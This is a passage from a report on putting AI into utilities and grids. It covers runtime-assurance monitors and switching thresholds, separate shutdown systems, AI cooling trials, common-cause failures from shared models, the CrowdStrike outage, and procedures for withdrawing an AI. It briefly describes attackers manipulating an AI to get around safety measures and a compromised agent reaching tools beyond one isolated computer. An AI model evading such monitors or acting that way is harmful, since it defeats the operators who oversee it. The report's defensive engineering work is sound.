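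4. The monitor gives control back to the AI when the plant is well inside the safe region again.

The monitor has to act while the trusted controller can still prevent an accident, so it needs a stricter check than whether the plant is within its limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

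For example, suppose the level in a water tank must stay below 95 per cent, the pumps can raise it by up to 3 percentage points a minute, and stopping the flow takes 2 minutes. In the worst case, the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 points after the monitor steps in, so the monitor must switch at 95 − 6 = 89 per cent.

Now suppose the reading is 3 minutes old. The level may already have risen by 9 points since then, so the monitor must switch when the reading shows 80 per cent. In general,

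switching level = limit − fastest rise × (stopping time + age of the reading).

Suppose also that the utility keeps the tank at least half full for firefighting. The AI can use the space between 50 per cent and the switching level, for instance to pump water when electricity is cheap:

| Situation | Switching level | Space the AI can use |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 95 − 3 × 2 = 89% | 39 points |
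| Reading 3 minutes old | 95 − 3 × 5 = 80% | 30 points |
| Current reading, one of two equal pumps locked off | 95 − 1.5 × 2 = 92% | 42 points |
| Current reading, flow takes 4 minutes to stop | 95 − 3 × 4 = 83% | 33 points |

Stale data reduce the AI's working space by nearly a quarter even though no equipment has failed. The monitor can use the same formula to decide when to switch if the data link fails. If the last reading was 74 per cent, the level could reach 89 per cent after 5 minutes, so the monitor must switch by then. A real design would also add a margin for sensor error and the time between checks.

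The monitor needs no information about how the AI works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism therefore does not become harder to check as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the checks when the controller changes. This would be very useful to a utility whose vendor updates its model every few months. However, Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

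### Where runtime assurance breaks down

The calculation works only if engineers know the safe region, which is unusually easy for a tank. If the stop valve has become stiff and takes 4 minutes to close, but the monitor still assumes 2, it switches at 89 per cent and the level can rise another 12 points, enough to overflow the tank. Hobbs and colleagues warn that any safety guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model it is based on.

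A transmission grid has thousands of variables to watch, compared with the tank's one. Methods for calculating a safe region in advance generally do not scale to systems of that size, and the regions they produce can be much smaller than the true safe region. The alternative is to simulate the trusted controller's response at each step, but the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it looks.

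Overestimating the safe region is dangerous, and underestimating it makes the monitor switch needlessly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address needless switching by calculating safe regions for many conditions in advance and choosing among them during operation. The table's row with one pump locked off is a simple example. Their monitor can also choose among several trusted controllers. In tests on a path-following robot, it kept the robot safe when they injected faults, and its checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. The analysis tracked only the robot's distance from its path and the error in its heading, so the method is still far from being able to cover a grid.

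Needless switching can also wear out equipment. If the monitor returned control of the tank to the AI as soon as the level fell to 88.9 per cent, the AI might start filling again at once, and the pumps would stop and start all day. A common remedy is to wait for a clear release condition, such as a level below 80 per cent. Another is a safety filter, which makes the smallest change to the AI's command that keeps the plant safe. Jäger and colleagues note that small fluctuations near the boundary can also switch a filter's correction on and off rapidly. As with the breaker, operators may also ask someone to switch off a monitor that steps in too often.

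Most seriously, the monitor may rely on the same faulty sensor as the AI. If the tank's level gauge sticks at 70 per cent, the AI keeps filling, the monitor does not intervene, and the tank overflows even though both are working as designed. The allowance for old readings does not help if the stuck gauge still sends new timestamps.

Some decisions have no physical limit that a monitor could check. Suppose two substations report faults and an assistant recommends sending the only available crew to the wrong one. The recommendation breaks no limit on flow, pressure or temperature, and the operator may learn only hours later that it was wrong. Thapa and colleagues give a similar example of an unsafe but plausible diagnosis. Such decisions depend on the weaker safeguards already described, such as independent information, a person with time to think and records of how earlier advice turned out.

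### Keeping the shutdown system separate

Many plants already have a safety shutdown system, which stops the process when a reading passes a fixed limit, giving up the service to prevent something worse. Runtime assurance instead tries to keep the service going under another controller. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report cited by Sharma and Pursiainen, covers the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. The US standards agency NIST is planning a profile on trustworthy AI for infrastructure, and *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists fail-safe controllers with fully predictable behaviour among the features that could make autonomous robots and vehicles more trustworthy.

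The shutdown system should have its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the process, and the AI should have no way to change its limits. For example, a tank could have a float switch near the top, wired directly to a fast valve. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate an AI's data, model or software to get around safety measures. This is much harder if the safety measure has no connection to the AI.

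Invented figures show how much this separation matters. Suppose the AI would overfill the tank 10 times a year if nothing stopped it, and the monitor and the shutdown system each fail on 1 in 100 of these occasions. If they fail independently, the tank overflows 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. If both read the same gauge and nearly all their failures come from it, the tank overflows about 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.

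The figure of 10 occasions a year matters too. A cautious human operator might need the shutdown system once in ten years, but an AI that saves money by working close to the limit could need it much more often. Each occasion is another chance for the shutdown system to fail, so operators should count how often it and the monitor step in. A rising count may also be an early sign that the AI has gone stale.

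### AI control of data-centre cooling

Data-centre cooling has one of the longest public records of an AI gaining authority. In 2016, Google's AI recommended cooling settings and managers decided whether to use them. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that this saved around 40 per cent of cooling energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes operators' complaints that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google responded by letting the AI control the cooling directly in several data centres.

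Every five minutes the system sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The AI discards actions it has low confidence in and any that break the operators' constraints, then sends back the best remaining settings. The local control system checks them against its own constraints before using them. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and operators can return to the ordinary on-site rules at any time. Over the first nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to about 30 per cent.

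Cooling ordinary buildings turned out to be harder. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane at two sites. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load, and excluded the two hours after each handover. Trane had also tuned its controller beforehand, so the AI was measured against a strong baseline. The savings of 9 and 13 per cent are much lower than Google's, but probably more reliable.

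| Site | Authority | Saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, from 2016 | Advice | Around 40% of cooling energy | Not given |
| Google data centres, 2017–18 | Bounded automatic control | 12%, rising to about 30% | The same sites before AI control |
| University cooling plant | Bounded automatic control | 9% | Tuned conventional controller |
| Mixed-use building | Bounded automatic control | 13% | Tuned conventional controller |

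The trials also show how difficult it can be to write good limits. The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. The software could guarantee the first 59 by never choosing a forbidden action. It could only predict whether an action would break one of the other 24, so it added a margin for its own uncertainty. At times the managers' constraints combined to leave no permitted action. Some constraints were so tight that the conventional controller broke them as well. Luo and colleagues had to work through these cases with Trane and the building managers, who had never needed to state their rules so exactly.

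The later evidence is mixed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent from AI control in a working data centre, but also criticism that others could not reproduce Google's 40 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from the building trials as coming from two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

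One way to keep a learned controller within temperature limits is to penalise it in training whenever it breaks them. Another is to correct its actions automatically. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that a system that first learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected automatically broke temperature limits far less often than one trained with penalties, and still saved a substantial amount of power. This suggests that, at least in cooling, an outside limit can work better than training the AI to stay within limits.

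### Grid control and control-room assistants

AI control of transmission grids is at an earlier stage. Much of the research concerns topology control, which means changing the connections at substations to steer power away from overloaded lines. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that switching, unlike changing generator output, has no operating cost, and that a learned controller may find useful actions unknown to human dispatchers.

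The French transmission operator RTE and its partners have run a series of competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network, on simulated grids. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) summarises them. Learned controllers can do well on these benchmarks, according to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), but human operators must also be able to audit their recommendations. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) adapts the approach of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, and *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) covers generator output as well as switching.

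Topology control suits runtime assurance in one respect, because software can simulate a switching action before anyone carries it out. The software can calculate each line's loading (its flow divided by its limit), then repeat the calculation with each remaining line lost in turn. With line A open and line C out, line B's loading would be an acceptable 350 / 400 = 0.875, but losing B would leave the town without power, so the monitor would reject the advice to open A.

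However, if the simulation relied on the stale note, the monitor would approve the action, and the operator's own study would pass too. A grid monitor's approval is therefore reliable only if its record of the breakers is accurate.

Language-model assistants have come closer to real control rooms, mostly in an advisory role, as with California's pilot assistant for outage reports. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro), an article from the software company OATI, draws on a 2026 panel about field experience with such tools. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, announced in May 2026 that it would study advanced AI for the grid, starting in a simulated control room. In July it partnered with Amazon Web Services to develop and test tools for operators there (PNNL, 2026). According to the release, which AZoM republished, researchers hope to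 reduce invented answers by combining learned models with explicit knowledge such as the physics of power flow, but the release gives no error rates.

### What tight limits cost

PNNL's researchers also offer an argument for giving AI more authority. Data centres can change their demand within tens of milliseconds, and Todd Hay said in the July release that people cannot operate at that speed. This is a good argument for automation, a weaker one for AI, and weaker still for language models. Where a simple protective device can respond within milliseconds, it should do so, and the AI can work on slower tasks such as choosing the device's settings for the next hour.

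The more general objection is that tight limits remove much of the benefit. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that Google gave up some energy savings by keeping its AI within a narrow range. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimated that better settings could have saved one facility 126.8 megawatt-hours over 2023 without a cap on the savings, 82.1 with one, and 13.4 if only actions that passed the study's reviewer filters were counted. The strictest limits would have given up about 89 per cent of the possible savings. But all 126.8 megawatt-hours were worth only about $7,600, so even a small risk of overheating the equipment could outweigh them. The balance between benefit and risk would be different for a system like Entergy's, if it really prevents hundreds of outages.

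Limits on the AI can loosen over time. *LC-Opt* (2025), on liquid cooling for supercomputers, describes a gradual way to do this. Engineers first develop the controller and its limits in simulation, then test it with real hardware outside production. Next, the controller runs in shadow mode, where it receives live data and its decisions are logged but not carried out. It gradually takes over real control only after these stages.

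The right length for shadow mode depends on how often the AI makes decisions. If 3,000 independent decisions contain no serious mistake, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of such mistakes is below 1 in 1,000. A cooling controller that decides every five minutes makes 3,000 decisions in just over ten days, although successive decisions are not really independent, and ten days in spring are little evidence of how it will perform in August. An assistant that drafts one restoration plan a week would need 58 years. Evidence for giving the AI more authority builds up quickly for small, frequent decisions and hardly at all for rare, large ones, where a mistake does the most harm. Simulated storms can add cases, but only of the kinds that someone thought to simulate.

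## Shared models, vendors and updates as a common cause of failure

Tight limits on an AI protect its operator from that AI's failures, but they help less when one fault reaches many operators on the same day or disables an AI and its backup together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures*, collect definitions from several industries. The international standard IEC 61508, on the safety of electronic control systems, covers only failures across the channels of a single system. The nuclear industry's definition covers any components that fail together or within a short time because of a shared cause. It suits AI better because it can include components that belong to different companies.

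### How separate operators come to share a fault

Suppose ten neighbouring utilities buy load forecasts from four vendors, all of which take their temperatures from the same weather service. Each utility's forecast has an error with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the whole region is 100 × √10 ≈ 316 megawatts. If the errors all come from the weather service, the forecasts are too high or too low together, and the regional standard deviation is 10 × 100 = 1,000 megawatts. On a cold evening, all ten utilities could be short of power at once, with no neighbour able to sell them any.

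Thapa and colleagues list other things operators can share, namely models, hosting services, software libraries, document collections and update channels, and warn that one upstream compromise can reach everyone who relies on them. These dependencies can also connect networks that engineers have kept physically apart. An operator may not know about a shared dependency, because two assistants with different names and vendors can send their questions to the same model in the same data centre.

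Sharing can also remove an independent check. In 2003, the grid coordinator MISO phoned its neighbour PJM and learned that its own model was out of date. If both had relied on one vendor's data feed, PJM might well have confirmed the mistake.

### Why a second channel protects less than it seems

Suppose a control room has an AI that warns of faults and a backup system that does the same job. Each has a 1 per cent chance of failing during the year, and nobody discovers a failure until the annual test. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent.

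The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) use in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both. If p is the chance that one channel fails, then

P(both fail) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)².

With β at 5 per cent, this gives 0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009, or about 0.06 per cent. That is six times the figure for independent channels, and the shared causes account for about 85 per cent of it.

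| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both fail in a year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 10,000 years |
| 5% | 0.06% | 1,700 years |
| 15% | 0.16% | 640 years |
| 20% | 0.21% | 480 years |
| All | 1% | 100 years |

If the shared cause would also disable a third channel, adding one leaves the chance of losing everything at about 0.05 per cent. With two channels, making each ten times more reliable cuts the chance of losing both to about 0.005 per cent, which is still 50 times what it would be if they failed independently. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's fuller formula, in which the shared-cause part of the failure probability also grows with the time between tests, so testing twice as often roughly halves that part.

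β seems to be higher in practice than engineers assume. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. For valves, fire dampers, detectors and other safety equipment, they suggest values of 11 to 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the industry's handbook. The rates varied widely, and some installations had no shared failures in certain equipment groups.

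Those figures concern physical equipment, which wears out at different times. Two copies of the same program given the same input will usually make the same mistake, so β for such mistakes is close to 100 per cent. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled alarm program in 2003 and failed 13 minutes later. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to software in digital control systems.

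Engineers can use nuclear plant records to estimate the fraction of failures that are shared. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) does this for the US regulator with data through 2020. AI seems to have no comparable record. For two products built on the same model, a cautious analyst could start near 100 per cent and lower the figure only if tests show that the products make different mistakes.

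### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-documented case of this kind involved an ordinary programming error, not an AI model's mistake. CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. It runs partly in the kernel, the most powerful part of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of Falcon, including its AI models, went out in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out small files of detection rules to respond quickly to new attacks, and customers could not delay these.

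In February 2024, version 7.11 of Falcon introduced a new type of rule. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the type's definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for nearly five months because the early rules and all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard accepts any value, so Falcon never needed to read the missing input. The new type passed a stress test in March, and four sets of rules then worked normally on customers' computers.

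On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which required a particular value in the 21st place. A program called the Content Validator had checked them, but it also expected 21 inputs, so it let them through. CrowdStrike relied on the validator, the March test and the earlier successes, and did not run the new rules in Falcon before release. When Falcon looked for the 21st value, nothing in the code stopped it from reading memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The layers of testing had a common-cause failure of their own, because none of them compared the definition with what the code supplied.

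CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes it went to every online Windows computer running version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's software, without a trial on a small group first. Customers who had stayed a version or two behind as a precaution received it at the same time as everyone else. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports grounded flights and interrupted hospital care.

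Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, because many could not stay running long enough to download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) told customers to restart each such machine in a recovery mode, find and delete the faulty file, and restart again. Encrypted machines might also need a recovery key. If a hospital group had 5,000 crashed computers and each took 15 minutes to repair, 20 technicians would need more than 60 hours each, or nearly eight full shifts. By 29 July, the number of Falcon installations online on Windows was about 99 per cent of what it had been the week before the update.

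*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34 per cent. The researchers were already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware. Of the 1,098 disrupted services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. About 58 per cent of the services with a measured recovery time were back within six hours, while 8 per cent took more than two days.

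Some of those disruptions would have happened anyway. But by one of the researchers' measures, patient-record connections stopped responding 128 times on the day of the update, compared with an average of 6 times a day in the two weeks before. The scans could not show whether any patients were harmed.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs, stopped Falcon from reading past the end of the list, and begun testing every new set of rules. It releases them in stages and lets customers decide when and where to install them. Microsoft started to redesign Windows with the security companies, a collaboration that Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, calls unprecedented. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a preview, due that July, that would let security products run outside the kernel, where a fault should be much less likely to crash the whole computer.

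A bad AI update could be easier to repair than this one. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, it can restore the old version for all customers at once, without anyone visiting a machine. The bad update could also be much harder to notice. Crashed computers are obvious within minutes, but an assistant that has become slightly worse at reading topology notes keeps giving plausible advice, and every customer may be following it.

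### When more operators on one grid use AI

Operators can also harm a shared system without sharing any fault, when many of them act alike. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, explored this with a simulated electricity market.

Their model, adapted from Wang and colleagues' work of 2020, has two kinds of operator. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators decide how much to take for their customers. Each looks after its own payoff, but everyone pays a penalty when supply and demand differ. The score for the grid as a whole is

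consumers' benefit − cost of generation − penalty × |demand + losses − supply|.

At each step, some operators randomly lose their connection, and one randomly chosen operator may change its output or demand if it is still connected. It picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(T × payoff), so it usually picks one with a high payoff but occasionally picks a poor one. With T = 1 and only two options, an option worth 5 units less than the other has about a 1 in 150 chance of being picked, so operators would pick it about seven times in 1,000 steps.

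The researchers gave AI operators one advantage at a time:

- They could consider every possible option, while operators without AI considered only those close to their present one.
- They got more turns.
- They lost their connection half as often.
- They chose the best option more reliably.

The experiments included settings with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI operators of each kind, and settings with AI only among the generators or only among the aggregators. Each setting had 50 runs of 1,000 steps.

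Only the wider choice of options caused problems. With one AI operator of each kind, the grid's score rose slowly and steadily towards its maximum. With a few more of each kind (Tapia and colleagues say three in one place and six in another), it rose faster and stayed fairly stable. With larger numbers it rose quickly, but more and more runs then fell to a much worse level. An AI operator could occasionally make a very large bad move that the next operators often could not compensate for. The operators without AI steadied the grid because their mistakes were small.

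When AI operators were also restricted to nearby options, the grid settled at a stable score. The best possible score is about zero. Compared with a grid that had only a few unrestricted AI operators, the restricted grid ended roughly 65 times further below zero, and the bad level was about 300 times further below. This supports range and rate limits on AI control, but also suggests that overly tight limits can lose most of the benefit.

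These results do not support much broader conclusions. The simulation contains no AI, only operators with more options. Because the researchers changed one capability at a time, the main runs provide little evidence about an AI that both considers more options and chooses better among them, which seems the more likely kind. The model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, so it cannot produce a blackout. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the original model. Wang and colleagues had reported the lower stable level but not the maximum near zero, so the high point from which the fall is measured may depend on how RAND built its version.

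In a summary of its energy research, RAND recommends testing AI in regulatory sandboxes before companies use it on the grid, and requiring power companies to report their use of AI. Both seem sensible even if the simulation is wrong. The summary also describes a separate model of a very cold week in Europe, in which AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. Keeping AI off the grid to avoid shared failures would mean losing benefits like these.

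There is very little direct evidence on AI failures that spread between operators. CrowdStrike's error was not an AI failure, and RAND studied a simulated grid. Only 23 of the 226 sources in the CSIRO review cover spread across systems, and Thapa and colleagues say only that AI "plausibly" adds new routes. The case for taking precautions now rests mainly on the arithmetic of shared causes and on experience with other software.

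### Defences and their limits

An AI bill of materials lists what an AI product contains and depends on, such as the model and its version, the training data, the software libraries and the company that hosts it. CISA advises operators to request this list from vendors and to ask where they host their models. If the lists for a utility's main assistant and its backup include the same model, the utility knows that the backup gives little protection against that model's errors. Thapa and colleagues consider the tools for making these lists immature, so operators cannot yet trace every dependency.

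A list also covers only one operator, so a regulator is better placed to spot that eight utilities rely on the same model. New York's regulator could do this if the AI inventories it ordered in September also named the underlying model and its host.

Bills of materials and digital signatures establish where a component came from and whether anyone has altered it, but they do not prove that it will behave safely. CrowdStrike's faulty file was genuine, came through the proper channel, and had passed the company's validator.

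Pinning a version means the operator keeps using a version it has tested until it decides to change. The CrowdStrike customers who stayed a version behind had pinned the program but not the rules it read. A utility using an AI assistant would need to pin the model, its standing instructions, the software that connects it to other tools and, as far as possible, the documents it consults. But a pinned model becomes stale and misses security fixes, and a vendor that hosts it may eventually withdraw it.

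Staged updates go to a small group first and reach the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines, and stopped there, 85,000 would have crashed. Errors in advice take longer to show up than crashes. If a new version of the grid assistant gives wrong advice 1 time in 100, and the trial site asks for 50 recommendations a day, the site needs six days, or 300 recommendations, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, and someone has to check every answer. A vendor trying to block an attack already under way may not be able to wait that long.

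When an update is rolled out in stages, utilities that rely on each other in an emergency should not be in the same group, and neither should a main control room and its backup.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, has to work when the updated system does not. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file quickly, but the crashed machines could not fetch the correction. A safer design keeps the last good version on the device and returns to it automatically after a few failed starts. If an AI gives bad advice without crashing, a person or a monitor has to trigger the rollback. Rollback also does not undo any switching that operators have already done on the AI's advice.

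Using different models reduces β, but counting vendors probably overstates the reduction. Two vendors may build on the same model, and separate models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes. Hauge and colleagues also count maintenance and operating procedures among the causes of shared failures, so one team could misconfigure both products in the same way. For many tasks, a non-AI check is the best second channel. The comparison with live breaker positions, for example, is a better check on the grid assistant than a second AI because it uses different data and a few lines of ordinary code.

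Diversity has drawbacks as well. Ten utilities with ten different models must test and secure all ten, and a small vendor's model may be worse than the one they could have shared. If the shared model fails once in 50 years and each separate model once in 10, every utility will have five times as many failures with its own model. Separate models could still be the better choice if neighbours can help when one utility's model fails but not when all ten fail at once.

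Operators can secure some of these defences by contract. Besides the terms already mentioned, on describing AI features and reporting signs of improper advice, CISA suggests one that lets the operator control when AI features are on or off. CISA does not say how quickly vendors should report these signs, so a utility should set a deadline in hours in the contract. It would also be worth requiring notice before each update, with a right to postpone it.

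A contract can require a vendor to report faults, but the vendor can only report those it has noticed. A right to switch a feature off is of little use if the device will not run without it, and compensation does not restore a lost service. Small utilities may lack the bargaining power to get such terms at all. They could negotiate together, but they would then probably buy the same model.

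## Withdrawing the AI and restoring the service

A vendor may need days to find out why its AI went wrong, and the town needs water and electricity in the meantime. So the operator's own staff have to take the AI out of service, run the system without it and decide when to bring it back. CISA advises operators to add AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to their existing safety and incident procedures. That seems better than a separate AI plan, because a crew under pressure will probably follow the procedure it knows.

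### The order of a recovery

The table lists the steps for a utility and suggests who should decide at each one.

| Step | Who decides | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Operator on shift, or a monitor | Written thresholds |
| Decision to withdraw | Shift manager, or the operator if time is short | Written authority to act without asking the vendor |
| Containment | Operator, with IT staff | A list of the AI's connections, accounts and dependent tools |
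| Fallback | Shift manager | Conventional controllers, practised staff, current data on paper, a list of priority customers |
| Evidence preservation | Security staff | Logs stored where the AI cannot change them |
| Diagnosis | Engineers, with the vendor | A contractual right to the vendor's records |
| Repair or rollback | The manager who owns the AI | Dated copies of the model, its settings and its data |
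| Checks | An engineer who did not do the repair | Test cases, including the incident itself |
| Staged return | Senior manager, with the shift manager's agreement | Conditions for each stage |

A good trigger for withdrawing the AI is clear enough that people will rarely dispute whether it has been met. CISA recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls below a set level. For the grid assistant, the trigger could be two disagreements in one shift between the topology notes and the live breaker positions.

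According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop a compromised agent, because it can reach several tools and connected services. To contain the agent, staff also need to cancel its passwords and access keys, then find the advice it has already given, including orders waiting for approval and studies that used its output.

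Staff can easily destroy evidence when they are rushing. A restart can erase what was in the computer's memory, and the AI may answer differently when engineers repeat a question. Staff can contain the AI and keep the evidence by cutting its connections but leaving it running. Someone other than the operator should do this so that it does not delay the switch to the fallback.

### Detection-to-containment time

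Detection-to-containment time runs from the AI's first unsafe behaviour until staff confirm that its effects are contained. Thapa and colleagues make it one of their five criteria for judging whether AI is fit for critical infrastructure. It is the sum of the times needed to detect, validate and escalate the problem, decide, act and confirm the result.

Suppose an AI that adjusts generator output relies on an out-of-date limit for a transmission line and overloads it. The line can carry the extra current for 15 minutes before it sags dangerously. The alarm waits 4 minutes to rule out a brief spike. The operator spends 6 minutes checking that the meter is right and 5 reaching the shift manager, who takes another 5 to decide. Suspending the AI and reversing its commands takes 3 minutes, and confirming that the load has fallen takes 2. These steps take 25 minutes in total, 10 more than the line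 can safely carry the extra current.

| Step (minutes) | Original plan | Operator may suspend the AI alone | Also a second meter on the same screen | Also a faster alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Validate | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Escalate | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decide | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Confirm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 16 | 12 | 9 |

The crew is 10 minutes late and no single step takes that long, so speeding up one step can't close the gap. A faster alarm, which is probably what a vendor would offer first, would only cut the total to 22 minutes. Letting the operator act alone would save 9 minutes and cost almost nothing, but the crew would still be one minute late.

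A crew doesn't take the same time every night. If its total time varies with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, a crew that averages 12 minutes will miss the 15-minute deadline about one time in six, while a crew that averages 9 will miss it about one time in 44.

The operator could instead suspend the AI first and check the meter afterwards. If the operator can act alone, this takes 4 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 10 minutes. However, false alarms also suspend the AI. If there is one every four days and each suspension lasts an hour, the AI is off for about 1 per cent of the time, which is a small loss when a good fallback exists. For overloads that must end within seconds, only automatic switching to a trusted controller is fast enough.

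The sum also depends on when timing starts. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators went almost an hour and a half without alarms before anyone told the IT staff, and counting from that point would have left out the delay. In a drill the trainer knows exactly when the fault began, so drills give better figures than most real incidents.

### What takes over, and how the handover can go wrong

Withdrawing the AI can itself create a hazard. An agent may be halfway through a switching sequence, with one line open and the next not yet closed. A cooling AI may have been holding the water at 9 °C while the conventional controller was last set to 6 °C, so all the chillers start at once when the conventional controller takes over. Designers can reduce both risks by marking safe stopping points in each sequence and by having the conventional controller continuously copy the current settings.

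Shutting down the whole service is often worse. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, cites the 2021 Colonial Pipeline incident. Attackers broke into the company's IT systems, the company shut down the largest US fuel pipeline as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week.

Conventional automation should usually take over first, with people manually doing whatever it cannot. Suppose an AI runs 40 pumping stations, and three people are on shift who can each run four by hand, or 12 in total. The other 28 stations need a simple controller that keeps each tank's water level within a fixed range, which may use more electricity but maintains supply. If the utility removed those controllers to save money when it installed the AI, it has to choose which districts lose water.

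An operator should decide before withdrawing the AI which customers it must keep serving and at what level. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide to isolating vital systems, tells operators to identify critical customers and set a target for serving them, such as megawatts of power or gallons of water a day.

### Norsk Hydro's weeks on paper

In March 2019 ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium and energy company Norsk Hydro. The attack involved no AI, but few companies have described a long fallback to manual operation so openly. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the first sighting of a ransom note at 22:45 GMT on 18 March. At about 03:00, the head of enterprise service management decided to shut down more than 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers.

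The effects varied widely. The hydropower plants were unaffected because Norwegian regulations require them to be separate from the company's IT platform, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Hydro said that four of its five business areas kept production close to normal using laborious manual procedures. The fifth, which makes extruded aluminium products, was running at roughly half capacity that Friday, and at 70 to 80 per cent when the company next reported, with its building systems unit almost at a standstill. Argus Media later reported that most of the extrusion business had reached 85 per cent and building systems about 60.

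Idaho National Laboratory estimates about three weeks of manual work and more than a year to full recovery, while Hydro's communications chief, Halvor Molland, says most of the group went six to eight weeks without computers. The company puts the cost at about 800 million kroner, roughly $93 million at the exchange rate in Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M – $41M in the first week after cyberattack*, although Idaho National Laboratory gives a lower figure of over $71 million. The first full week cost 300 to 350 million kroner, around two-fifths of the total, so preparations that help in the first few days are probably worth the most.

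Some machines were so automated that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back to help, and Hydro concluded that it should put some manual controls back. Few companies could count on retirees for long, because each year fewer people remember how the plant worked before automation. Practice can slow the loss of skill, but the evidence on AI and skill loss suggests it may not prevent it.

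Most of the factories could still run their machines, but they also had no customer lists or order books, and staff searched wastepaper baskets for printouts. A Belgian plant worked almost normally because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday. A control room could likewise print the list of line outages and the current switching plan at the start of each shift.

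Hydro had an advantage over a power grid because a factory can run at half output for a week and catch up later, whereas a grid that can supply only half of demand has to disconnect some customers.

### The November 2026 ground stop

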